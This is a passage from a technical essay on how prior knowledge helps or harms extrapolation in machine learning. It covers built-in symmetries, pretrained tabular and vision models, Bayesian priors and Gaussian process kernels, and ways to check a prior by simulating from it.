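| Invariant | 92.5% | 63.1% | 76.2% |
| Theoretical ceiling for the invariant network | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The network did slightly better than the ceiling, probably because in some fonts a 9 is not exactly an upside-down 6. On the other eight digits it roughly matched or beat the unconstrained network, so average accuracy alone would not have shown that the losses were limited to 6s and 9s.

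A false symmetry can be harmful even if no two training inputs contradict each other. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to push a red block to the left and a yellow one to the right, with different shades of grey marking the two sides of the table. The greys never swapped sides, so no scene was the mirror image of another, and the theoretical limit on the success rate was still 100%. But a network that treated mirror images alike could tell left from right only by learning which grey marked which side. It succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

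A modeller who is unsure which symmetries hold can assume a smaller group of them, such as quarter turns instead of all rotations. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) finds that assuming too small a group is safe but brings only part of the benefit, while assuming too large a group reduces accuracy. In its setting, averaging over a correct group leaves accuracy on held-out labels unchanged, so any drop is evidence that the group is wrong.

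Testing on held-out data can reveal that a built-in symmetry is wrong only if the data include cases where the symmetry fails. Suppose the training and held-out images contain 6s but no 9s. A network built to ignore rotations would lose no accuracy on the held-out images, but it would later classify every 9 as a 6.

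## Relying on a model pretrained on broad data

All of these methods require someone to state the prior knowledge, as a symmetry, an equation or a choice of inputs. When nobody can, a modeller may start from a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large and varied dataset.

Pretraining can replace explicitly stated prior knowledge in two ways. First, it widens the support of the training data, so fewer cases lie outside it. If the pretraining photographs include cows on beaches, a cow on a beach is no longer an unfamiliar input. Second, it gives the model a learned prior over tasks. After training on many prediction problems, a model favours the kinds of pattern that were common in them, even on a problem whose data are new.

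### A prior made of synthetic tables

The learned prior is easiest to study in tabular foundation models, which predict missing values in a table, because their developers often choose the prior themselves. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates random tables to train the model TabPFN. The program draws a random causal graph and gives each link a function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, plus Gaussian noise. Some of the graph's variables become the table's columns, and one becomes the target.

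TabPFN is a transformer that was trained on about 100 million tables to predict hidden targets in each table from the rest of the table. Its weights were then fixed. Given a new table, it returns a probability distribution for each missing target in a single pass. On classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than an ensemble of the strongest conventional methods did after four hours of tuning.

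The single pass approximates Bayesian prediction. Let $D$ be the rows with known targets, $x$ a new input and $q$ the network's predicted distribution for its target $y$. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, show that the average training loss is

$$E\big[-\log q(y\mid x,D)\big]=E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,D)\,\|\,q(y\mid x,D)\big)\big]+\text{constant}$$

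Here $p$ is the exact Bayesian prediction, which averages over all the mechanisms the program could have drawn, weighted by their posterior probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only if they are equal, so the loss is lowest when $q=p$.

Suppose each "table" is two tosses of a coin. In half of the tables the coin lands heads 80% of the time, and in the other half 20%. Among the tables that start with heads, the second toss is heads in $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$. A network trained to predict the second toss therefore has the lowest loss if it predicts a 68% chance of heads after a first head. Bayes' rule gives the same number, though nobody programmed the rule into the network.

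Such a network averages over mechanisms, so it can make predictions unlike anything in its training tables. Müller and colleagues trained one only on step functions, and its predictions were smooth because many different steps could fit the same points. Another, trained on sine waves and sloping lines, could fit a gently sloping sine wave.

The approximation becomes worse for tables that the program rarely generates. As the researchers made the data less probable under the prior, though still possible, the network moved away from the exact posterior and towards copying the nearest known target. When data has zero probability under the prior, the theory doesn't determine the prediction. In one example, 100 small networks trained on only two inputs, 0 and 1, all predicted both correctly, but their predictions for inputs in between varied widely.

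A learned prior, like any other, matters most when data are scarce. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues, 2025) used TabPFN to infer the parameters of scientific simulators. With 100 simulations, TabPFN substantially outperformed networks trained from scratch on most tasks. With 1,000 or 10,000, it was still competitive, but other methods did better on some tasks.

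### Real tables and new groups

*Beyond IID* (2026) compares three tabular foundation models with eight conventional methods on 142 real datasets. The foundation models matched or beat tuned conventional models on most kinds of table with up to 100,000 rows. They did worse on larger tables, and on grouped data, where the test rows come from a hospital or country absent from the training rows. They also did worse on time-ordered data, mainly because those tables tended to be large.

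For the newest version of TabPFN, the developers adjusted the synthetic prior towards grouped data, among other changes. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), it ranked first overall on the same benchmark, but tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still did best on grouped, time-ordered and large tables. On grouped and time-ordered tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these ensembles. The gap has therefore narrowed quickly, perhaps partly because of the change to the prior.

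### What the prior contains about physics

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) compares four tabular foundation models with six conventional methods on tables generated from 316 physical equations, for which the right answer is known exactly. It tests them on inputs from the training range and on inputs from a surrounding region twice as wide.

TabPFN-3, the predecessor of TabPFN-3.5, had the best average rank in nearly every comparison, even after the researchers tuned the conventional methods. With 2,000 training examples, its average rank in the surrounding region was 8.5 among 26 entries, compared with 9.9 for the best conventional method. But a method can rank well and still predict poorly, and Tenachi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly fail in similar ways outside the training range.

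One example is a damped oscillator, such as a weight bobbing on a spring, with 200 noiseless measurements between times 0 and 2. All four foundation models reproduced the motion in that interval, but none continued the oscillation beyond it. Their predictions flattened out within about half a period and settled near the resting position. The real weight also ends up there, so the predictions were better than repeating the last value.

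The models' uncertainty estimates were also wrong for exact laws. An 80% interval should contain the true value 80% of the time, however many examples the model receives. With 10% noise in the measurements, the intervals came close to that. Without noise, the share of true values they contained rose towards 100%, so the intervals were too wide. The noise at every link in the synthetic tables could explain this, but TabICLv2, a model pretrained on tables of the same general kind, had the problem only mildly, so the cause is still unclear.

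Tenachi and colleagues also found no evidence that the models exploit physical units. Suppose the time of a pendulum's small swings could depend on its length in metres, the strength of gravity in metres per second squared and its mass in kilograms. Only one combination of these comes out in seconds:

$$T=C\sqrt{\frac{\text{length}}{\text{gravity}}}$$

Anyone who uses the units needs only one measurement, to find the constant $C$. A tabular model receives three columns of numbers without units. In the tests, the models' errors depended on the number of columns. For most models, the errors hardly depended on how much the units simplified the problem. TabPFN-3 had its largest lead on equations that units determine up to a constant, but those are all simple power laws, which probably makes them easier.

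### Pretrained models on the sine task

Aguilar and colleagues gave two pretrained models the sine task from the previous section. TimesFM is a model for forecasting time series. The errors outside the training window were:

| Model | Raw input | With sine and cosine of the input |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

On the raw input, TabPFN did worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 100%. The weights were the same in both columns, so the difference came from the modeller's knowledge that the function is periodic, which turned extrapolation into interpolation.

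Taking logarithms did not help TabPFN in the same way. For data from $y=x^2$, its error was 80.3% on the raw numbers and 85.4% with logarithms of both input and target. The logarithms of the test inputs still lay outside the training range, and TabPFN's predictions stayed within the range of the training targets. A pretrained model can therefore need test inputs within the training range as well as a suitable representation.

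TimesFM did fairly well without help, presumably because its prior favours repeating waves. The same preference causes errors when the data only look like a wave. Aguilar and colleagues also gave it data from the Taylor polynomial that nearly equals the sine inside the window. TimesFM still continued the sine, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. A prior learned in pretraining is still an assumption, and it is harder to inspect than one that is stated explicitly.

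### How far robustness comes from familiar images

With images and text, it is harder to separate the effect of the learned prior from the effect of training data that covers more kinds of input. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from pairs of images and captions, and handled sketches and other unusual pictures much better than earlier classifiers. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) summarises later research, which found that the variety of the training images mattered more than their number or the captions. When researchers removed drawings, paintings and other non-photographic images from the training data, CLIP's robustness fell to about the level of the earlier classifiers. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) points out that the styles used to test CLIP may already have been in its training data.

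Yet close similarity to the training images explained less of CLIP's success than researchers had first believed. To separate the effects, Kempf and colleagues trained their own CLIP models on controlled mixtures of images and tested them on sketches of certain objects:

| Training images | Accuracy on the sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
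| The same, plus sketches of other objects | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Variety alone closed 10.6 points of the 24.8-point gap between the first and last rows. The models generalised to a style they had never encountered, but training on sketches of the tested objects improved accuracy more. The models failed on rough doodles, another style in the study, even when trained on the most varied mixtures.

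Adding sketches of other objects slightly lowered accuracy, so partial coverage of a new style can be worse than none. Kempf and colleagues suspected a spurious correlation, in which the model learns that a sketch always shows one of the objects it saw in sketches during training. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

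Each part of a system may also have gaps in its own training data. Many models that answer questions about images connect a pretrained image network to a pretrained language model through a small adapter. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports that such a model fails on zebras if the adapter's training pairs contained none, even though the image network and the language model can each handle them. *OODBench* (2026) adds that for models with very large training sets, the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution is no longer well defined. A user often cannot tell whether a new image is in-distribution.

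### New mathematics and the interpolation argument

Mathematics provides strong evidence against a simple reading of these results, that pretrained models only interpolate between training examples. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

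*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two further examples from that year: formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's model could not have copied its disproof of Erdős's conjecture from its training data, because nobody had disproved the conjecture before.

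Each step in such a proof may still resemble steps in the training data, even if the whole argument is new. Unlike in most other subjects, the rules are also the same for old and new cases. In flood modelling, for example, patterns learned from water levels below the top of a dike may not hold once the water rises above it.

Search and automatic checking may add a good deal to what fitting alone provides. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in a share $p$ of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

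$$1-(1-p)^k$$

which is 99.3% for $p=0.01$ and $k=500$. A proof checker can pick out a correct attempt. Without one, the user has 500 attempts, of which about five are correct, and doesn't know which.

Reinforcement learning can use the same checker to reward correct proofs. Successful kinds of argument then become more probable, $p$ rises, and the model can move on to harder problems. The checker effectively supplies new labelled data from outside the original training set, much as an experiment does. Fitting still matters, because search is very unlikely to succeed if the model gives the necessary idea almost no probability. The mathematical results don't show how much each part of the method contributed. They are also weak evidence about questions that have no checker, such as how much damage an unprecedented flood would do.

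### Capable once, but not every time

When nothing can check a model's answers, one correct answer among many attempts is of little use, so the model has to be right each time. Kelly and colleagues tested this with 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all, that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But the probability of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, averaged over the families, was 85.8% for these five models and 92.4% for the best, GPT-6.2 Astra.

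If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would mean that it answered about $0.978^{16}\approx70\%$ of questions correctly on all 16 tries. It did better because it got a few questions wrong almost every time and was very reliable on the others. Repeating a question and taking the most common answer would therefore correct few of its errors.

These error rates are not typical, because the researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. A single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but people and models struggled with different tasks. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but among the hardest tasks for the models. So a person's sense of what is easy is a poor guide to where a model is reliable.

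Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. In 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, such as by giving the textbook solution to a riddle after the researchers had changed its key condition. So systems from the same year as the new proofs can still give a well-known answer when a small detail makes it wrong.

In Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, extra reasoning helped mainly with text. It raised the consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A likely reason is that a model can recheck a calculation by reasoning, but cannot recover a detail it misread in the image.

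### Checks before trusting a pretrained model

A modeller can start by checking what the pretraining data covered and whether they included the test cases. Searching for dataset names is not enough because, as Tenachi and colleagues point out, it would miss a table generated from the same equation under another name. They therefore also compared the models' ranks on tables that were in the pretraining data with their ranks on similar tables that were not. They found no sign of contamination, though the comparison would not have detected an effect smaller than about one rank. Using data collected after the model's release avoids most of this problem.

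The test data should also resemble the data the model will be used on. In an example from *Beyond IID*, an analyst looking for fraud among past transactions can test on a random sample of them, but one who wants to stop future fraud has to test on later transactions. On two grouped datasets, random splits drastically changed the models' ranking. The comparison should include an ordinary, well-tuned model, since *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* finds that pretraining does not always bring an advantage.

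If the modeller knows of a period, a unit or a conservation law, it is worth supplying it as an input, as with the sine, and comparing the results with and without it. After fine-tuning (continuing the training on new data), the model needs to be tested again on unfamiliar cases. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, a standard method for making features the same across environments left CLIP less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning did, probably because the network lost much of what it had learned in pretraining.

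Warnings that a model may be wrong also need testing. *ViLU* (2025) studies a network that predicts when an image classifier will be wrong. Pretraining this network on the classes it would later be tested on lowered its average false positive rate, at a true positive rate of 95%, from 68.6% to 63.1%. The rate rose on several datasets, and even the lower average is too high to rely on the warnings alone.

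Finally, the modeller can repeat important questions with small changes in the details and count the failures. After 16 correct answers in a row to independently chosen questions, the true error rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row.

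## Setting a Bayesian prior and working out when it helps

A pretrained model carries a prior that its users can hardly inspect. A modeller can also write a prior down, as a probability distribution over slopes or whole curves, and use Bayes' rule to combine it with the data. The modeller can then calculate how much of a prediction comes from the prior, and how wrong the prior can be before it does more harm than good.

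### The best prediction if the prior is right

Besides the prior, Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, which is the probability $p(D\mid f)$ that a model $f$ gives to the data, including its assumptions about noise. Suppose the true function really is a random draw from the prior, and the data follow the likelihood. For any prediction $a$ at an input $x$, the expected squared error given the data is

$$E\big[(f(x)-a)^2\mid D\big]=\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid D\big)+\big(a-E[f(x)\mid D]\big)^2$$

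The choice of $a$ doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if $a$ is the posterior mean. The equation holds whether or not $x$ lies in the training range, so the posterior mean is the best prediction everywhere. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) proves the corresponding result for predicted probabilities scored by log-loss. This result explains why TabPFN's training leads it towards Bayesian prediction.

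The reliability of a Bayesian extrapolation depends on whether the prior's assumptions hold beyond the data. A prior over straight lines, for example, gives every curve zero probability. If the true relation bends just beyond the data, the posterior mean is still a straight line, and its stated error does not account for the bend.

The likelihood can be wrong too. Suppose a machine switches between two unrecorded modes and, at the same setting, produces 0 in one and 10 in the other. Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock (2026), in *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*, explain that a model with one curve plus noise fits a single compromise curve, here near 5, and more data only narrow the posterior around it.

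The guarantee also holds only on average over all the true values that the prior could produce, while the modeller faces just one of them. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) shows that the posterior mean is biased whenever the data leave some error in the estimate. It pulls estimates towards the centre of the prior, so it tends to underestimate unusually large values and overestimate unusually small ones. If the prior is right, the reduction in noise outweighs this bias on average.

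### Directions that the data never update

Suppose a crop's yield is $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ plus noise, where $x_1$ is fertiliser and $x_2$ is irrigation, and nobody irrigated any of the training fields. Since $x_2$ is always 0, the data have the same probability for every value of $w_2$. If the priors of $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent, the posterior of $w_2$ is therefore exactly its prior. Let $\tau$ be the spread (standard deviation) of that prior. The variance of the prediction for a field with $x_2=3$ is

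$$x_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_1\mid D)+9\tau^2$$

Adding data from more fields shrinks the first term but does not change the second. With $\tau=0.5$, irrigation contributes a standard deviation of 1.5 to the prediction, however many fields are in the data.

Even when every input varies in the training data, some combination of inputs may not. If farmers always apply fertiliser and water in equal amounts, the data determine only the sum of the two weights, $w_1+w_2$. Suppose the true weights are 3 and 1, and both priors are centred on 0 with the same spread. With plenty of data, the posterior mean splits the sum of 4 equally, so it predicts 2 for a unit of fertiliser alone instead of the true 3. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, prove a general version for the first layer of a neural network: in any direction in which the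 training inputs never vary, the posterior of the weights is the same as their prior. The next section describes how this harms predictions when pixels that were always dark in training are bright at test time.

If the prior links the weights, data about $w_1$ can also reduce uncertainty about $w_2$. Suppose the modeller believes that the two weights have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8. Learning $w_1$ exactly then reduces the spread of $w_2$ by 40%, even though no field was irrigated. This reduction is only as reliable as the assumed correlation, which the modeller cannot check against the training data.

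### A slope with and without a prior

Most directions lie between these extremes. The data constrain them, but too weakly for a prediction far outside their range. For example, suppose a modeller wants to predict $y$ at $x=10$ for the line $y=wx$, whose true slope is 1, from 25 measurements. The measurements are evenly spaced at $x=-0.96, -0.88, \ldots, 0.96$, and each has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

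The variance of the least-squares slope is the noise variance divided by the sum of the squared inputs:

$$v=\frac{1}{\sum_i x_i^2}=\frac{1}{8.32}\approx0.12$$

The standard error of the slope is therefore about 0.35, and that of the prediction at $x=10$ is ten times as large. A Gaussian prior with centre $m$ and spread $\tau$ turns the least-squares slope $\hat w$ into a weighted average:

$$\text{posterior mean}=\frac{\tau^2\,\hat w+v\,m}{\tau^2+v},\qquad \text{posterior variance}=\frac{\tau^2v}{\tau^2+v}$$

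The table gives the results at $x=10$, where the true value is 10. The stated error is the standard deviation that the model outputs, and the actual error is the root-mean-square error over many repetitions of the 25 measurements.

| Prior for the slope | Average prediction | Stated error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Centre 1, spread 0.1 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Centre 0, spread 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 9.2 |
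| Centre 0, spread 1 | 8.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The two narrow priors give the same stated error, although one is nearly right and the other is off by more than nine times that amount. In this model the stated error depends on the prior's spread, the noise and the inputs, but not on the measured values of $y$, so it can't show when the prior conflicts with the data.

A prior with a spread of 0.1 outweighs these data because its precision (one over the variance) is 100, while the 25 measurements together have a precision of 8.32. The prior therefore counts as much as 300 further measurements from the same range. One measurement at $x=10$ would also have a precision of 100, so a modeller who can take one should compare its cost with the risk of trusting the prior.

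The prior with centre 0 and spread 0.1 would work well if the true slopes came from that distribution. Its typical error at $x=10$ would then be 0.96, while that of least squares would still be 3.5. But the prior suits a slope of 1 poorly, because that slope lies ten spreads from its centre.

### The break-even rule

Let $\delta$ be the distance between the centre of the prior and the true slope. The posterior mean has a bias of $v\delta/(\tau^2+v)$, and its variance over repeated data is $\tau^4v/(\tau^2+v)^2$. The prior lowers the expected squared error if the squared bias plus this variance is less than $v$, the error of least squares:

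$$\frac{v^2\delta^2+\tau^4v}{(\tau^2+v)^2}<v$$

Multiplying out and dividing by $v^2$ leaves

$$\delta^2<2\tau^2+v$$

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) states the rule in this form for regressions with uncorrelated inputs. In the slope example, the rule gives $\delta<\sqrt{0.02+0.12}\approx0.37$, so a prior with spread 0.1 helps if its centre lies between about 0.63 and 1.37. The limit is the same at $x=10$ as at $x=1$, because both sides grow with $x^2$, but the gain or loss in squared error is a hundred times larger at $x=10$.

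With little data, $v$ is large and even a poor prior can help. A prior with centre 0 and spread 0.1 gives a smaller error than least squares with only three evenly spread measurements, but a larger one with four or more. With 2,500 measurements, its error at $x=10$ is still 1.1, compared with 0.35 for least squares. With 250,000, the two errors are 0.037 and 0.035. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) makes the general point that a prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but that the influence of an incorrect prior may take many more observations to fade.

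As $v$ approaches zero, the condition becomes $\delta<1.41\,\tau$, which a true value drawn from the prior meets 84% of the time. So when data are plentiful, even a correctly specified prior slightly increases the expected error in about one case in six.

In an unobserved direction, least squares does not determine the weight, so there is no least-squares error to compare with. The posterior mean stays at the centre of the prior, and the squared error in the weight is $\delta^2$. In the irrigation example, this gives a squared prediction error of $9\delta^2$ at $x_2=3$. The prior's spread changes only the stated error in that direction, so a prior centred nearer the truth predicts better than one centred further away, even if its spread is wider.

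The modeller can't apply the rule directly, because $\delta$ is unknown, but can calculate $v$ from the inputs and the noise, and then ask whether the truth could plausibly lie further from the centre than $\sqrt{2\tau^2+v}$. If it could, the spread is too small. Differentiating the error with respect to $\tau^2$ shows that, for a given centre, the best spread equals $\delta$. In the table, the prior with centre 0 and spread 1 has this spread, so no other spread around that centre gives an error below 3.3.

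### Kernels as beliefs about trend, period and smoothness

For a whole curve, a Gaussian process does the same job as the prior on the slope, and the modeller states beliefs about the curve by choosing the kernel $k(x,x')$, the covariance between its values at $x$ and $x'$. The squared-exponential kernel, whose predictions return to the prior mean outside the data, expresses only smoothness. Corani, Benavoli and Zaffalon (2020), in *Time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes needs priors*, combine it with others, including

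$$k_{\text{linear}}=s_0^2+s_1^2\,x\,x',\qquad k_{\text{periodic}}=s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\sin^2(\pi|x-x'|/p)}{\ell^2}\right)$$

The linear kernel restricts the function to a straight line and gives the same predictions as Bayesian linear regression. Under the periodic kernel, the function repeats exactly with period $p$, and $\ell$ sets how smooth it is within each period. Adding two kernels models the function as a sum of two independent parts. Multiplying a periodic kernel by a squared-exponential one with a long length scale lets the repeating pattern change slowly.

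A forecast from two exact measurements can depend heavily on the kernel. Suppose sales were 1 unit above their long-run average a year ago and are 2 units above it now, and we want to forecast sales two years from now. The prior mean is zero, and the prior standard deviation for the squared-exponential kernels is 3.

| Kernel | Forecast | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, length scale 1.5 years | 1.1 | 2.6 |
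| Squared-exponential, length scale 15 years | 3.9 | 0.06 |
| Linear | 4.0 | 0 |

For the first row, the correlations at distances of one, two and three years are 0.80, 0.41 and 0.14. Solving the usual equations gives weights of −0.54 for the older measurement and 0.84 for the newer one, so the forecast is $-0.54\times1+0.84\times2\approx1.1$. All three kernels fit both measurements perfectly. The longer length scale makes the curve nearly straight over three years and leaves almost no uncertainty in the forecast, even though the forecast is based on only two measurements.

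Software usually chooses length scales by finding those that make the data most probable, which is unreliable for short series. Corani and colleagues therefore put priors on the length scales and variances themselves. They learned these priors from 350 monthly series, mostly economic and business data from a forecasting competition called M3, and tested the method on other series from M3 and an earlier competition, M1. The errors below are median absolute errors on standardised series, up to 18 months or 8 quarters ahead:

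| Test series | Gaussian process without these priors | With them | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, monthly | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| M1, quarterly | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| M3, monthly | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| M3, quarterly | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Without the priors, the Gaussian process was worse than exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives recent values more weight. Adding the priors made it about as good or better. The kernel was the same in both columns, so the improvement came from prior knowledge of roughly how fast such series change.

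A longer forecast, from the documentation of a popular software library, is scikit-learn's *Forecasting of CO2 level on Mona Loa dataset using Gaussian process regression*. It uses measurements of carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii from 1958 to 2001 and extrapolates to the present. Each part of the kernel states a belief, and the fitted length scales show how long a measurement remains relevant to that part:

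| Part of the kernel | Typical size | Correlation after 6 months | After 1 year | After 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth long-term change | 45 ppm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Yearly cycle that changes slowly | 2.6 ppm | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Irregularities | 0.5 ppm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

A forecast for 24 years ahead therefore carries over the yearly cycle almost unchanged and ignores the last irregularities. The separate cycle is necessary because seasonal changes can hide the trend. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reports a monthly average of 432.3 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide for May 2026, and NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* (2026) reports 431.4 ppm for June. Extending that fall for a year would give a drop of about 10 ppm, but the June figure was 1.8 ppm higher than a year earlier.

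The long-term part is the weak point. The scikit-learn example deliberately does not require the concentration to keep rising. Its prior is centred on the average of the old record, about 340 ppm, with a typical departure of 45 ppm. The June 2026 level is about 91 ppm above that average, or two typical departures, and the forecast eventually returns to 340 ppm. A modeller who expects emissions to continue could add a linear kernel to make that assumption explicit, but the assumption would be wrong if emissions stopped.

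### Where a prior can come from

Theory is the best source for a prior when it applies, because it can cover conditions that nobody has measured. It often gives the form of a relation but leaves a constant unspecified. In the exoplanet example, Kepler's law gives exponents of 1.5 and −0.5, so a modeller who trusts the law could centre narrow priors on those values.

Earlier studies can supply both the centre and the spread of a prior. Suppose five sites had slopes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, each measured precisely. The average is 1.0, with a standard error of 0.07. That standard error measures uncertainty about the average, so a prior for a sixth site should instead use the standard deviation between sites, which is 0.16. Even 0.16 is too small if the sixth site differs from the others in some relevant way, as it may well do in extrapolation.

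Experts often know what data should look like but cannot express that knowledge as a distribution over coefficients. *PriorWeaver* (2025) describes a tool for building an imaginary dataset, for example of people's incomes, education and age. The software fits the model to many samples from this dataset and smooths the resulting coefficients into priors. Experts can be overconfident, so a prior's spread deserves as much discussion as its centre.

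Language models are a cheap substitute for experts, but they similarly understate their uncertainty. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the prevalence of a disease in some country, with 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models gave better estimates, but more reasoning did not consistently help. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their true spread is 3.4 times what the intervals imply at 44% coverage, and 17 times at 9%.

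Hobor and colleagues largely corrected this with conformal prediction. They took questions with known answers, found how much wider the intervals had to be to contain 95% of the answers, and widened the intervals for other questions by the same factor. The correction depends on the new questions being similar in kind to the old ones.

Zou and Liu tested whether such priors improve regressions. They gave language models a description of each dataset and its features, and asked for the centre and spread of the prior on each coefficient. One dataset consisted of New York City house sales from May and June 2026, too recent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to have memorised. With 20 training examples, that model's prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best of several priors centred on zero. The gain fell to 3.4% with 35 examples and 2.2% with 50, and had vanished by 100,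 as expected from the break-even rule.

The results on other data were mixed. On 18 further problems, chosen by a fixed rule and again with 20 examples each, the prior clearly reduced the error in six, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It increased the error by 8.8% to 57% in four, and made little difference in the other eight. Two of the four were synthetic datasets whose descriptions did not match how the numbers had been generated. A prior centred on zero is hard to improve on in this comparison, because it is already a sensible choice for coefficients that are mostly small.

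Asking a language model again, rephrasing the prompt or asking another company's model does not help much. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 in all three cases, and an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. A modeller who treated the 20 answers as independent would divide the spread by $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ without reducing the error.

Zou and Liu traced much of the shared error to the models' tendency to report how the target varies with each feature alone, whereas a regression coefficient describes a feature's effect with the others held fixed. For example, houses with more bathrooms cost more partly because they are bigger, so a prior based on that association would overstate the value of adding a bathroom to a house of a given size. The resulting error is greatest for unusual combinations of features, where the data do least to correct it.

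The models were better at predicting the signs of coefficients than their sizes. On three problems that Zou and Liu generated from known formulas, such as the pressure drop in a pipe, the model gave every relevant coefficient the right sign and every irrelevant one a centre of exactly zero, but it got the sizes wrong. When the researchers replaced the feature names with labels like "feature_1", the models set the centres at or near zero. A language model may therefore be more useful for deciding which effects are positive, negative or absent than for estimating their size.

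### Checking a prior by simulating from it

A prior can imply absurd predictions even when its numbers look reasonable. To catch this before fitting, the modeller can run a prior predictive check, which involves drawing parameters from the prior, simulating data from each draw, and judging whether the results are plausible. *PriorWeaver* uses ten draws, and the analyst may find negative incomes or an impossibly high average in the simulated data. *Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models* (2026) drew 1,000 sets of parameters for an epidemic model and compared the simulated epidemics with the number of patients in intensive care.

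According to *PriorWeaver*, the usual procedure simulates at the inputs of an existing dataset. For extrapolation, the simulation also has to include the inputs for which the modeller wants predictions. Suppose a slope has centre 0 and spread 1, and $y$ is physically limited to between $-5$ and $5$. Practically every simulated line stays within those limits between $x=-1$ and $x=1$, but 62% of them are outside the limits at $x=10$.

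The problem is worse for growth. Suppose the prior for an epidemic's daily growth rate has centre 0.1 and spread 0.05. After ten days, about two-thirds of the simulated epidemics have grown by a factor between 1.6 and 4.5, which seems reasonable. After 60 days of unchecked growth, the same two-thirds have grown by a factor between 20 and 8,100. The forecast therefore needs a narrower prior for the growth rate, or a model in which growth slows as people become immune.

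*Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) warns that common graphs can mislead if their hidden assumptions don't suit the data. Counting the simulated values that break a known limit, as above, avoids this problem.

Passing a prior predictive check is weak evidence in favour of a prior. In *Beyond Shared Thresholds* (2026), a study of political attitudes, 100 draws from the prior produced wide ranges that covered all the observed frequencies of answers. This shows that the prior doesn't rule out the observed data, but a prior wide enough to pass can still be centred in the wrong place. Adjusting the prior until the simulations resemble the observed data uses the data twice, once in the prior and once in the likelihood, which makes the posterior too narrow. It is safer to compare the simulations with limits and typical values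 from outside the dataset.

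## Recognising a wrong prior and limiting the damage

A wrong prior can sometimes be detected from the data, but some wrong priors fit every training example and fail only in use. Other errors lie in the likelihood, when a scientific model omits part of the process or misdescribes the noise. A remedy for one fault can make another worse, so a modeller needs to know which one is present.

### A prior that excludes the truth

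Suppose a forecaster believes that a coin lands heads either 30% or 60% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. The first prediction is therefore a 45% chance of heads. In fact the coin is fair. Müller and colleagues use this example to show that more data can make a Bayesian prediction worse. If half of $n$ tosses land heads, the data favour 0.6 over 0.3 by a factor of

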